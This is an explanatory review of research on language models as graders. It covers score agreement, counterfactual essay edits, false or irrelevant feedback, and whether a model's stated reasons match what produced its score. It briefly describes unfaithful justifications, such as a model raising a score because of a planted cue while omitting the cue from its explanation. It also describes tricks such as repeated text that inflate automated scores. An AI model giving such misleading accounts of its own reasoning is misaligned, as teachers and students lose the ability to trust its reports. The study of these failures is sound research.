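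According to a summary by the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), the readers came within a point of each other on 92% of the essays, but e-rater came within a point of the readers on only 65%. Its scores were too high more often than too low. The readers gave very low scores to some essays that e-rater gave a 6, the top score. These essays repeated whole paragraphs or used key phrases from the question. Powers and colleagues reported in 2014 that later versions of e-rater flag such essays.

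The trick essays had no unedited originals, so nobody could calculate a score change. But the study had human scores for the manipulated texts, which most of the later studies below lack.

### Eight edits to English learners' essays

In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) applied the counterfactual test to language models. They found that the rubrics of four English exams and of ELLIPSE all cover accuracy, complexity of language, and organization. They devised eight edits that each raise or lower one of these qualities, and applied them to test essays from TOEFL11 and ELLIPSE. Software introduced errors and shuffled sentences. GPT-4 Turbo corrected errors, then rewrote the corrected essays in simpler or more complex language.

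The graders were BERT, two similar networks called RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and several language models that newer ones have since replaced: 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and Meta's Llama 3, from 2024. TOEFL11 scores are only low, medium or high, so the researchers converted the BERT-type networks' predictions to a five-point scale by counting the levels as 1, 3 and 5 and weighting each by its predicted probability. If BERT gave an essay a 20% chance of being low, 50% medium and 30% high, its score was 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.2.

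The table shows the average change in score on TOEFL11. The language models had a rubric but no scored examples. The two rewrites appear to be compared with the corrected essay, not the student's original.

| Edit | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Misspell 30% of words in half the sentences | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
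| Add subject–verb agreement errors to half the sentences | −0.22 | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Swap 30% of words in half the sentences | −1.26 | −1.13 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| Make the language more complex | +0.42 | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Make the language simpler | −0.69 | −0.35 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
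| Shuffle sentences across the essay | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| *QWK with human scores* | *0.74* | *0.74* | *0.41* | *0.38* | *0.39* |

BERT had high agreement with the human raters and GPT-4 had low agreement, but BERT's scores were barely affected by the order of ideas. When an essay's sentences were put in random order, BERT's scores fell by only 0.01 points, while GPT-4's fell by 0.29.

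A grader that uses a narrow range of scores will show small changes for every edit, so comparing raw changes across graders can mislead. Dividing the effect of shuffling by the effect of misspelling for the same grader gives a fairer comparison. This ratio is 36% for GPT-4, 34% for Llama 3 70B and 1% for BERT, so the contrast between BERT and the other two remains.

A likely reason is that BERT learned from 9,900 essays whose sentences were all in the students' original order. If good organization and good English usually went together in those essays, BERT could learn to score them without using sentence order.

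Wang, Hu and Zhao conclude that BERT-type networks are weak at assessing organization and that language models follow the rubrics more fully. Their results support this clearly for BERT compared with the OpenAI models, but less clearly for the other models. RoBERTa's scores fell more than Llama 3 70B's when sentences were shuffled within paragraphs. On ELLIPSE, shuffling the whole essay lowered scores by 0.10 points for RoBERTa and 0.07 for DeBERTa, compared with 0.06 for Llama 3 70B without examples. On TOEFL11, RoBERTa's scores fell more after the milder shuffle than after the drastic one, so it was probably responding to something other than the logic of the essay.

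Shuffling is a narrow test of organization. A shuffled essay still contains phrases like "first of all" and "in conclusion", so a grader that rewards them would respond to organization in ordinary essays, but its score would not change when an essay is shuffled.

Wang, Hu and Zhao attribute the language models' low agreement largely to severity. When the prompt included three scored essays, GPT-4's QWK on ELLIPSE rose from 0.26 to 0.47, but shuffling the whole essay lowered its score by about as much as it had without the examples (0.23 points, compared with 0.19). The examples seem to have improved the model's use of the scale without making it less sensitive to order.

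### Did the edits change only what they were meant to?

The researchers checked GPT-4 Turbo's rewritten essays by measuring seven properties, such as length, rarity of vocabulary and errors per word. They reported differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Correction reduced errors per word by 5.1 standard deviations on TOEFL11 and 1.9 on ELLIPSE. The corrected essays also kept their meaning, with a cosine similarity to the originals of about 0.94, compared with about 0.75 for the more complex versions and 0.82 to 0.85 for the simpler ones.

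The prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo to keep the original length when simplifying essays, but on TOEFL11 the simpler versions were 1.1 standard deviations shorter. The 0.69-point drop in BERT's scores may therefore be due to length.

The errors the software added could also affect more than accuracy. Misspelling 30% of the words in half the sentences means that about 15% of all the words are misspelled, on top of the student's own mistakes. Wang, Hu and Zhao print GPT-4's feedback on an essay about parks before and after this edit. GPT-4 wrote that the original begins with "a clear topic sentence" but that the introduction of the misspelled copy "lacks a clear thesis statement", although the sentences made the same points in the same order. Perhaps the misspelled introduction was too hard to follow, or perhaps the misspellings made GPT-4's assessment of everything else more negative.

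Human graders do something similar. Jansen and colleagues (2021) varied the spelling errors in four essays by learners of English and had 51 trainee teachers assess them. The errors lowered the teachers' ratings of almost every quality, not just spelling. In a second experiment, the effect was smaller among participants who had learned about this bias beforehand.

Wang, Hu and Zhao report no human scores for their edited essays. They infer from the rubrics whether each edit should raise or lower the score, but the rubrics don't specify by how much, so the 0.29 points that GPT-4 took off for a shuffled essay could be too little or too much. One essay they print, about a student's plan to open a shop, has only five sentences, and the shuffled version is nearly as easy to follow as the original. A human rater might reasonably give both the same score.

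It wouldn't take many raters to find out whether humans react to shuffling more like GPT-4 or more like BERT. Suppose one rater scores each original, another scores the edited copy, and each makes random errors with a standard deviation of half a point. The error in the difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.71 points. Averaging over 200 essays reduces this to 0.05, which would be precise enough to distinguish the two reactions.

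### Complex language or rare words?

Making the essays' language more complex had the largest effect in the study, raising Llama 3 70B's scores on ELLIPSE by 1.63 points on a five-point scale. For the same essays, GPT-4's scores rose by 0.96 points and BERT's by 0.31, while DeBERTa's fell by 0.08.

In the corrected version of the shop essay, the student writes, "I am going to sell high-branded shoes, clothes, and other collectibles." The complex version has "Within this emporium, I intend to offer an array of premium-branded footwear". ELLIPSE's rubric partly supports a higher score for the complex version, since its criteria include varied sentences and "less common words". But they also include appropriate word choice and precise meaning, and "emporium" is an odd word for a teenager's shoe shop.

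Rare words seem to have done more than elaborate sentences to raise Llama's scores. On ELLIPSE, simplification shortened sentences by 2.2 standard deviations and reduced their grammatical complexity by 1.9, but made the vocabulary only 0.3 standard deviations more common. Llama's scores barely moved (+0.03). The complex versions had sentences only 0.4 standard deviations longer and 1.2 more complex in structure, but their vocabulary was 5.1 standard deviations rarer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because simpler sentences may also have made the essays clearer, which could have offset a penalty for plainness.

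Any preference a model has for its own prose can't be the main reason the scores rose, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the complex versions and Llama's scores rose more than GPT-4's.

### Does sensitivity survive fine-tuning?

Wang, Hu and Zhao also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on human-scored essays to see whether it could gain agreement without losing its sensitivity to the rubric. With just 100 ELLIPSE essays, its QWK rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to BERT's 0.68. The table shows how shuffling affected its scores after training on different numbers of essays:

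| Training essays | Shuffle within paragraphs | Shuffle across the essay |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| 50 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| 100 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| 200 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| 400 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| 800 | −0.14 | −0.23 |

The version trained on 200 essays is an exception to the researchers' claim that the model "consistently" kept its alignment with the rubric as training increased. Its scores didn't fall after either kind of shuffling, and they hardly changed when the software added agreement errors (−0.01). The researchers also report that agreement with human scores (QWK) had nearly levelled off at 200 essays, so someone who looked only at QWK would have had no reason to reject this version. The sensitivity returned at 400 essays, so the exception was probably a chance result of one training run rather than a steady effect of training.

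### Can readers spot the edit from the feedback?

Wang, Hu and Zhao next asked whether the edits showed up in the feedback as well as in the scores. GPT-4, with three scored examples in its prompt, graded 200 ELLIPSE essays and an edited copy of each, and then wrote feedback on organization, language use and conventions. There were 25 pairs for each edit. Three graduate students in linguistics compared the two pieces of feedback in each pair without seeing the essays. For the misspelled essays, for example, they had to decide which feedback pointed out spelling errors more clearly or more often. They could also answer that the two were similar or that they were unsure. The majority answer counted:

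| Edit | Change in GPT-4's score | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | +0.61 | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Misspell words | −0.71 | 68% | 0% | 32% |
| Add agreement errors | −0.27 | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| Swap words | −0.56 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| More complex language | +0.67 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Simpler language | −0.09 | 32% | 0% | 68% |
| Shuffle within paragraphs | −0.14 | 40% | 4% | 56% |
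| Shuffle across the essay | −0.23 | 20% | 8% | 72% |

Edits that changed the score a lot were usually easy to detect from the feedback. Shuffling the whole essay was an exception, although it lowered the score almost as much as adding agreement errors did. The annotators identified the shuffled essay in five of the 25 pairs and chose the wrong one in two. Random guessing on those seven pairs would do at least as well 23% of the time. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 already criticized the organization of most of the originals, so its comments on the shuffled copies looked much the same. A student reading such feedback couldn't tell that the sentence order had lowered the score.

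The annotators also had an easier task than a teacher would, because each question named the quality to look for. The results therefore don't show that they would have noticed the change unprompted.

### Changing what an answer is about

Wang, Hu and Zhao left content out of their eight edits because changing an essay's content also changes its language. This is a large gap, since a grader could pass all eight tests even if its scores didn't depend on whether an essay makes a good argument or answers the question.

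Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, kept each answer word for word and changed the question it was supposed to answer. Because the language is identical in both versions, it can't explain a change in score.

Their test presents students with situations such as a dispute between two leaders of a group project, and asks how they would respond. It measures skills like collaboration and critical thinking, so writing quality is outside its construct. The scoring system used OpenAI's GPT-5 series to identify relevant features in an answer and a regression to turn them into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers, averaging 54 words, and rescored them:

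| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Paste in a second copy of the answer | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence restating the situation | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Alter 30% of characters at random | 2.98 |
| Alter 40% of characters at random | 2.24 |
| Rewrite at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| Rewrite at a thirteenth-grade reading level | 3.22 |
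| Pair with another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Pair with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Answers paired with a question about a different skill lost 1.42 points, and 35% of them got the lowest possible score, compared with 4% of the originals, so the system was clearly responding to relevance. Answers paired with another question about the same skill lost half as much. Some of those answers may have deserved part of their score, because advice about one group conflict can apply to another. The system also checks for the same features in every question about a skill, so it may have given credit for general signs of collaboration in answers that didn't address the question. Human scores for the mismatched answers would help separate these explanations, but Walsh and Ivan report none.

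Repeating the answer, one of the tricks that had fooled e-rater, lowered the score. But Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, found that duplicated text easily fooled a fine-tuned DeBERTa scorer, and Walsh and Ivan put the average gain at 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The two systems differ in both design and training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the different results.

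Walsh and Ivan conclude that writing quality has little effect on their system's scores. The evidence on spelling is strong. Altering 30% of the characters, which leaves the text barely readable to a person, lowered scores by only 0.13 points. The reading-level results are less clear. They stress that versions up to about six grade levels apart got similar scores, but the average rose by 0.33 points from the simplest version to the most complex. Some of this rise may reflect lost content, since the simplest versions were also the shortest, at 42 words on average. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test.

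Ignoring spelling and sentence structure would be a fault in a writing exam, so this result can't show that these models would grade essays properly.

### When the edit itself is in doubt

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested how seemingly unimportant edits to short science answers affect a model's agreement with the original human labels. The model was Qwen 2.5 72B, which Alibaba released in 2024. Swapping in synonyms reduced agreement most. Typing errors and irrelevant extra words also reduced it, while paraphrasing hardly affected it.

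This is weak evidence that the model relies on particular words, because software chose the synonyms automatically. When Deng and colleagues examined two of the answers that the model had wrongly marked down, they found that a swap could change the meaning or break the grammar. In a science answer, replacing "mass" with "weight" can make a correct statement incorrect. The human label was given to the original wording, so a model that correctly lowers its grade would be counted as wrong. Paraphrasing had only a small effect, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on exact wording in general.

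Huang and colleagues took 26 good answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan and had Llama 3.3 70B make 104 damaged copies, each worse on one criterion of the rubric. The criteria included relevance to the task, relevance of the argument, grammar, vocabulary, cohesion and spelling. To check the edits, two trained raters separately compared each copy with its original, and both correctly named the damaged criterion in all 104 cases.

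For a quality like relevance, this is a better check than counting words or errors. It shows that the intended damage was recognizable, but not that everything else stayed the same. The raters knew that only one criterion had changed, and they didn't rescore the essays, so the study can't show how many points a grader should deduct for each kind of damage.

Huang and colleagues also used these pairs in their experiment on the models' internal activity. For five of the six criteria, shifting the activity towards the undamaged version raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. Spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect overall. For relevance of the argument, the shift had no detectable effect, though the method may have found a poor direction because it had only 12 pairs of essays.

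## How can a model reach the right score with a wrong justification?

A grader's score can be right or wrong, and so can its justification. Take a right score to be the one trained raters would give, and a right justification to be one that describes the work accurately and relies on qualities in the rubric. (Whether the justification also produced the score is a separate question.) Suppose trained raters would give the essay about a later school start, from the first section, a 4 for argument. A grader could then respond in four ways:

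| | Right justification | Wrong justification |
|---|---|---|
| Right score | 4: "Supports the claim and answers an objection" | 4: "Clear claim, but ignores what opponents think" |
| Wrong score | 2: "Answers an objection, but only briefly" | 2: "Never says when school should start" |

Score agreement counts both cells in the top row as successes, even though the student who gets the second comment will try to add something her essay already contains.

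Knowing how often a model's scores are right and how often its justifications are right isn't enough to tell how often it gives a right score with a wrong justification. If a model gives the right score on 85% of essays and a right justification on 80%, it could get both right on anywhere from 65% to 80%, which leaves between 5% and 20% with a right score and a wrong justification. Narrowing that range requires checking both on the same essays.

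Agreement figures also count wrong scores together, whether their justifications are right or wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of model judges on students' mathematics, describes two solutions in which the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too many points. That judge needs a stricter way of turning errors into points. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) includes an example, intended to show racial bias, in which ChatGPT gave identical student work 1 point out of 2 in one case and 0 in the other. Both justifications cited language errors, so a teacher who saw only one would have had little reason to doubt the score.

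### False statements and irrelevant ones

Some justifications are wrong because they misdescribe the student's work. *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*, a 2024 study by Jia, Cui and colleagues, gives an example in which GPT-4 suggested adding a table of contents to a project report that already had one.

Other justifications are true but irrelevant to the rubric or question. *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers* (2023) found that a language model gave students credit for material that the lectures hadn't covered and the question didn't directly require. The model described the answers accurately, since they did contain that material. Similarly, GPT-5 mini criticised a student's story for containing the codes that replace names in the ASAP collection. The codes were in the text, but the student hadn't written them.

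*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that versions of Llama and Qwen gave essays lower scores when the wording was informal or non-native. Informal language would be an irrelevant reason for a lower score only if the rubric did not score language.

A student can catch a false statement in a justification by rereading her essay, but she needs to know the rubric to catch an irrelevant one, which will seem convincing because it is true.

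A justification can also leave out what matters most. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) therefore rated justifications of essay scores separately for accuracy (containing only correct information) and relevance (including the necessary information). It used GPT-4o to compare a large model's justifications with those of a smaller model trained on them. The results show which model's justifications GPT-4o rated higher, but not how many were accurate.

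### Reading too much into an answer

In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) studied how the language model Mixtral-8x7B scores answers to middle school science questions. Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, described to the University of Georgia a mistake called "over-inferring." If a student writes that the temperature rises, the model assumes the student knows that the particles move faster, even though the student never wrote that.

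One question in the study shows how this mistake can leave the score unchanged. A girl cools one dish of water, heats another and leaves a third at room temperature, then drops a red-coated chocolate candy into each. Students have to explain what happens to the particles of water and dye. Experts wrote four rules for grading the answers as Beginning, Developing or Proficient.

Here is an invented answer: "The water particles and dye particles in the heated dish have a higher temperature, and the red spreads out more." Suppose each rule is worth a point, and 2 or 3 points make an answer Developing:

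| Expert rule | Careful grader | Over-inferring grader |
|---|---|---|
| Particles move slowly in cold water, faster at room temperature, and faster in hot water | 0 | 0 |
| Identifies water and dye particles | 1 | 1 |
| Identifies the particles' motion (faster or slower) | 0 | 1 |
| Is a meaningful sentence | 1 | 1 |
| Level | Developing (2) | Developing (3) |

The second grader's justification might say that the student understands that heated particles move faster. The student may know this, but the answer doesn't show it, and a teacher who trusted the comment would skip the one idea the student most needs to explain. On a three-level scale, smaller mistakes like this often don't change the score. If the grader had also credited the first rule, the answer would have become Proficient and the mistake would have shown up as a disagreement.

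Two mistakes can also cancel out. This may have happened when Examiner B and Claude Opus 4.6 both gave a Thai bar exam answer a 4. If B was right to reject the answer's conclusion, Claude's 4 belongs in the top right cell of the first table.

Experts don't always agree on what counts as reading too much into an answer. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe another student on that exam who reasoned about good faith without naming the relevant section of the code. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all named the section in their justifications and gave the student credit for the reasoning. Two of the three examiners also gave credit for it.

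### Mixtral's rules for twelve science questions

Wu and colleagues had Mixtral write its own scoring rules for 12 questions, including the one about the heated water, and compared these with the experts' rules. A program based on RoBERTa rated how close each pair of rules was in meaning. They didn't count how often Mixtral over-inferred.

Precision (*p*) is the share of Mixtral's rules that matched an expert rule. Recall (*r*) is the share of the expert rules that Mixtral's rules covered. The F1 score combines them:

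$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

For example, if Mixtral writes four rules and two of them match two of the experts' three rules, then *p* is 0.50, *r* is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57.

Mixtral wrote rules under four conditions. It always saw the experts' rules for at least one other question, and in two conditions it also saw either the question's holistic rubric or up to five student answers with their human scores. In a separate experiment, it scored 100 student answers per question using each set of rules. The table gives averages over the 12 questions:

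| Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 34.8% |
| Written by experts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.4% |
| Mixtral's, after seeing expert rules for one other question | 0.525 | 0.701 | 0.580 | 49.2% |
| Mixtral's, after seeing expert rules for the other 11 | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.664 | 49.4% |
| The same, plus the holistic rubric | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.752 | 54.6% |
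| The same 11, plus graded answers | 0.326 | 0.528 | 0.350 | 48.4% |

Graded answers made Mixtral's rules much less like the experts' rules, with F1 falling from 0.664 to 0.350. The drop was statistically significant, but the gain from the holistic rubric was not.

When Mixtral had the holistic rubric, it wrote no incorrect rules for nine questions. Wu and colleagues classified the incorrect rules it wrote for the same questions in two other conditions. When Mixtral had seen expert rules for only one other question, many of its errors were a matter of wording. For a question about a ball, the expert rule was that air particles inside move faster when the ball takes in heat. Mixtral wrote that they move slower at lower temperatures. The matching program counted this as wrong, although the physics is the same. The researchers partly defend the strict count, because a student who can describe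 cooling may not know what happens during heating.

After seeing graded answers, Mixtral mostly wrote rules with no scientific reasoning. One required only that the student's model show "the kinetic energy of the water molecules before and after heating". A student who thought heating slows molecules down could satisfy that rule. Wu and colleagues call such rules shortcuts. They point out that students who use the right keywords have probably also explained the science correctly, so a grader that looks for keywords will often give the right score. It will stop working if students learn to write the keywords without the explanation.

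The last column of the table supports this worry more than the researchers' analysis does. They report a rank correlation of 0.94 between F1 and scoring accuracy over the six conditions, and conclude that better rules lead to better scores. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. Raising F1 from 0.350 to 0.664 improved accuracy by only one percentage point, and even the experts' rules did only two points better than the rules written after seeing graded answers. Someone looking only at accuracy would hardly have noticed that most of those rules didn't match the experts' rules.

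Accuracy was also low in every condition. The test answers were spread evenly over the levels, so guessing would be right a third of the time on a question with three levels and half the time on one with two. Without any rules, Mixtral did no better than that. (The university's account, like the text of the paper, gives 33.5% instead of 34.8%, and just over 50% with the experts' rules.)

Suppose every question had three score levels and Mixtral either understood an answer or guessed at random. An accuracy of 50.4% would then mean that it understood about 26% of the answers and guessed right on another 25%, so about half of its correct scores would be luck, regardless of the justifications it wrote.

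A model may not grade answers by the rules it writes for a question. Wu and colleagues say they uncovered the rubrics models "used", but Mixtral wrote its rules in one experiment and was told to follow them in another. It could have written a good rule about particle motion and then passed an answer that mentioned only temperature, or written a keyword rule and graded more carefully than the rule required. *AutoSCORE* (2025) cites Wu and colleagues for the point that a machine can give the same score as a human but reason differently. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't compare the reasoning behind matching scores.

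### Keywords in graded answers

An older study shows a model apparently using keywords on real answers. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Decimal Skills and Feedback Generation in a Digital Learning Game* (2023), ChatGPT graded 5,142 explanations by players of a game that teaches decimals:

| | Human graders: correct | Human graders: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: correct | 830 | 1,118 |
| ChatGPT: incorrect | 170 | 3,024 |

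ChatGPT accepted the explanation "-0.9 is smaller than 0.6 because it is smaller", which gives no reason. On questions about comparing numbers, it tended to look for words such as "bigger" and "smaller". It agreed with the human graders on 75% of the explanations, less than the 81% that a grader would have reached by rejecting every one.

The 1,118 explanations that only ChatGPT accepted are the visible mistakes. The shortcut probably also influenced some of the 830 that both accepted, since a good explanation of why −0.9 is smaller is likely to contain the word "smaller". Those scores were right, but the counts don't show how many depended on the keyword.

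### How often is model feedback false?

Researchers have measured false statements mostly in feedback on assignments, which often comes without a score. In the study by Jia and colleagues, GPT-4 and an older model, BART, wrote feedback on 50 project reports from a graduate programming course. GPT-4's prompt contained five examples of reports with an instructor's feedback, while BART had been trained on 434 such examples. Two people checked each sentence of the models' feedback against the report.

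They classed 23.5% of GPT-4's feedback and 27.1% of BART's as hallucinated, meaning that the report didn't support it, though some of it could still be true. Of GPT-4's feedback, 9.8% contradicted the report, and the other 13.7% was unsupported but not contradicted. One comment in the second group recommended a larger font for the code. The comment was right only by luck, because the code was too small but the system had received no information about font size.

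These percentages are per sentence, but a student reads a whole message. If each sentence independently has a 9.8% chance of contradicting the report, a four-sentence message has a 34% chance of containing at least one contradiction.

In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) found a lower error rate when the model had the correct answers. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote 2,389 feedback messages for 70 students who took a mock statistics exam in Munich, and 167 of them (7.0%) contained an error. The rate was 11% for feedback on incorrect answers and under 3% for feedback on correct ones, perhaps because a wrong answer requires more explanation.

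The errors ranged from odd to misleading. In a question about owners of dogs and cats, GPT-4 mentioned birds and fish. Ten students wrote that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, and GPT-4 told them this was wrong and the answer was 30 cents. In another 14 messages, it showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic but explained a different, equally valid way to calculate it.

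Two of the exam's 38 questions produced 64 of the 167 faulty messages. In one, GPT-4 read from an earlier table instead of the new one. In the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable as a number of children. Since the same mistake can reach dozens of students, teachers could find many of the errors by checking a few messages per question. The 7.0% error rate may be too low, because one researcher screened all the messages and a second checked only the flagged ones. But the researchers also counted anything that might confuse a beginner as an error, which may have raised the rate.

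More recent models seem to make fewer false statements, but the evidence is weaker. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DeanLLM*, had ten commercial models each write 200 pieces of feedback on computer science assignments. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 then checked them for statements that contradicted the assignment, the rest of the feedback or known facts:

| Study | Model | Share with an error | Checked by |
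|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4 | 9.8% of feedback contradicted the report; 13.7% had no support in it | Two people |
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 7.0% of messages | Two researchers |
| Qian and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano | 19.5% of messages | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 1.0% of messages | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5% of messages | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 |

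The gap between GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, and the larger models is probably real, but the exact rates are doubtful. On this kind of error, the checker's agreement with human experts had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.362, compared with an average of 0.704 for the human coders. The checker was also a version of GPT-4.1, so it may have missed mistakes that GPT-4.1 tends to make. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table.

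### Marking scores and justifications separately

To fill in the four cells of the first table, experts would have to mark both the score and the justification for the same piece of work. *SAS-Bench* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this. Language models wrote 4,109 answers to questions from China's national college entrance exam, many with deliberate mistakes. Eighteen subject experts divided each answer into steps, scored each step and the whole answer, and labelled the errors from a fixed list. Sixteen models from 2025 or earlier then did the same marking.

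Scoring the steps can reveal mistakes that cancel out. Suppose an answer has two steps worth 2 points each. The expert gives 2 and 0, and the model gives 0 and 2. QWK registers no disagreement, because both totals are 2. Lai and colleagues replace QWK's penalty with one that includes the steps:

$$W = \alpha\,\frac{(r-r')^2}{(N-1)^2} + \frac{1-\alpha}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{(s_k-s'_k)^2}{(N_k-1)^2}$$

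Here *r* and *r′* are the two total scores, *s* and *s′* are the scores for each of the *m* steps, and *N* is the number of possible scores. The weight α sets the balance between totals and steps. If α is 0.5, the first term in the example is 0 and the second is 0.5, half the maximum penalty.

Agreement was generally lower by this measure than by QWK, so some totals matched despite disagreements about the steps. Exceptions included the small model MiMo-7B-RL, which did better on the new measure for three sets of questions.

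The researchers also compared how often the model and the experts named each type of error. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, had the best average on this comparison, but its results varied widely:

| Questions | Agreement on scores, including steps | Agreement on types of error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, short answer | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics, gap-filling | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| English, gap-filling | 0.73 | 0.19 |
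| Chinese, gap-filling | 0.95 | 0.86 |

On the gap-filling questions in mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 gave scores similar to the experts' but explained differently what was wrong with the answers. On the short-answer questions, its explanations were similar to the experts' but its scores differed.

However, the error measure is crude. It is a rank correlation between each grader's total count of each type of error, calculated separately for low-, middle- and high-scoring answers. If an expert finds a calculation error in one answer and a misread question in another, and the model swaps the two, the totals still match, so the measure can be high even when the model's explanation of each answer is wrong. Mathematics also has only nine types of error, so a few differences can change the measure a lot.

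Lai and colleagues gave some of the weaker models five answers with human scores as examples. For short answers in physics and mathematics, the models' total scores moved closer to the experts', but agreement fell once the steps were included. Graded answers also moved Mixtral's rules away from the experts' and didn't improve its scores.

None of these studies reports counts for all four cells, but the Munich exam data give an upper limit for one. In ten of the 167 faulty messages, GPT-4 had rejected a correct answer about holiday spending, so at most 157 messages, or 6.6% of the total, combined a correct verdict with feedback that the researchers considered faulty.

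Counting the cells also depends on experts agreeing on which justifications are right. In *Beyond Scores* (2024), five information technology teachers rated the accuracy of model feedback. On students' actual answers, their agreement was only 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rating errors can easily outnumber the wrong justifications. If 5% of justifications are wrong and experts misjudge one in ten, they will reject 14%, and about two-thirds of those will be right.

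## Does a model's justification show what produced its score?

An accurate justification can still be unfaithful, like the grammar grader's in the first section. Suppose trained raters would give the essay about a later school start a 4, but the model receives it with a note attached: "An earlier rater gave this essay a 5." The model gives it a 5 and writes, "Clear position with good support, and the writer answers an objection."

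This justification is plausible, since a teacher would accept it. It also fits the score, because it praises the essay about as much as a 5 requires. It is faithful only if the qualities it names produced the score. If the model would have given a 4 without the note, the note was one of the reasons for the score, and the justification leaves it out.

Models can easily write justifications that fit a score without showing what produced it. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* gave Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, the human trait scores for ASAP essays and asked for a one-sentence explanation of each. GPT-4 rated these explanations as more coherent, accurate, complete and specific than the ones Llama wrote for its own scores. But Llama's own scores agreed poorly with the human ones (an average QWK of 0.40), so it was often explaining scores it wouldn't have given.

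### Which comes first, the score or the reasons?

A language model writes its output one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the prompt and everything written so far. If the score comes first, the explanation can't have caused it. The explanation may still be faithful, because whatever led the model to the score can also shape what it writes next. But the model may equally be justifying a score it has already given, as Lumley thought human raters often do. Kundu and Barbosa couldn't rule this out for ChatGPT's explanations in their study.

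If the model writes its reasons first, they are part of its input when it produces the score, so they may influence the score. A prompt in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* has the model describe what it observed in the response, explain how that maps to the rubric, and then give the score. Even with this order, the essay alone may determine the score, and the reasons may have no effect.

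Many newer models also reason at length before their visible answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that users can no longer switch this off in flagship models. A score at the top of such a model's answer may therefore depend on that reasoning, but it still can't depend on the justification below it.

Several studies have compared the two orders. Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, prompted Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to grade ASAP essays. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* trained a smaller model, T5, on human scores and Llama's explanations. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) had GPT-4 rate dialogues that contained flaws such as repetition:

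| Study | Model | Measure | Score first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and colleagues | Mistral 7B | QWK with human scores | 0.513 | 0.533 |
| *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* | T5, fine-tuned | QWK with human scores | 0.711 | 0.682 |
| *LLM as a Scorer* | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Average score given | 3.26 | 5.34 |

The two essay studies had opposite results, and the difference in Mistral's results is small. Stahl and colleagues used the best-performing prompt for each order, so the prompts also differed in wording. One of their score-first prompts asked for a grade and "an explanation for your score as well", which didn't require the model to give the score first. In an older test of ChatGPT, *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found neither order significantly better.

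Training T5 to write explanations improved its scoring. The version that wrote each explanation after the score reached a QWK of 0.711, compared with 0.664 for a version trained without explanations. Learning to write explanations evidently changed how the network scored essays in general, but the explanation of any particular essay had no effect on that essay's score because it was written afterward.

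In the dialogue study, GPT-4 gave similar reasons in both orders, although the average scores were two points apart. A reader couldn't have predicted the score from the reasons.

### Adding a cue

Agreement with human scores doesn't show whether a model's justifications are faithful, so researchers test them directly. In the most common test, they add a cue, a piece of information that shouldn't affect the answer, and check whether the model mentions the cue when it changes the answer.

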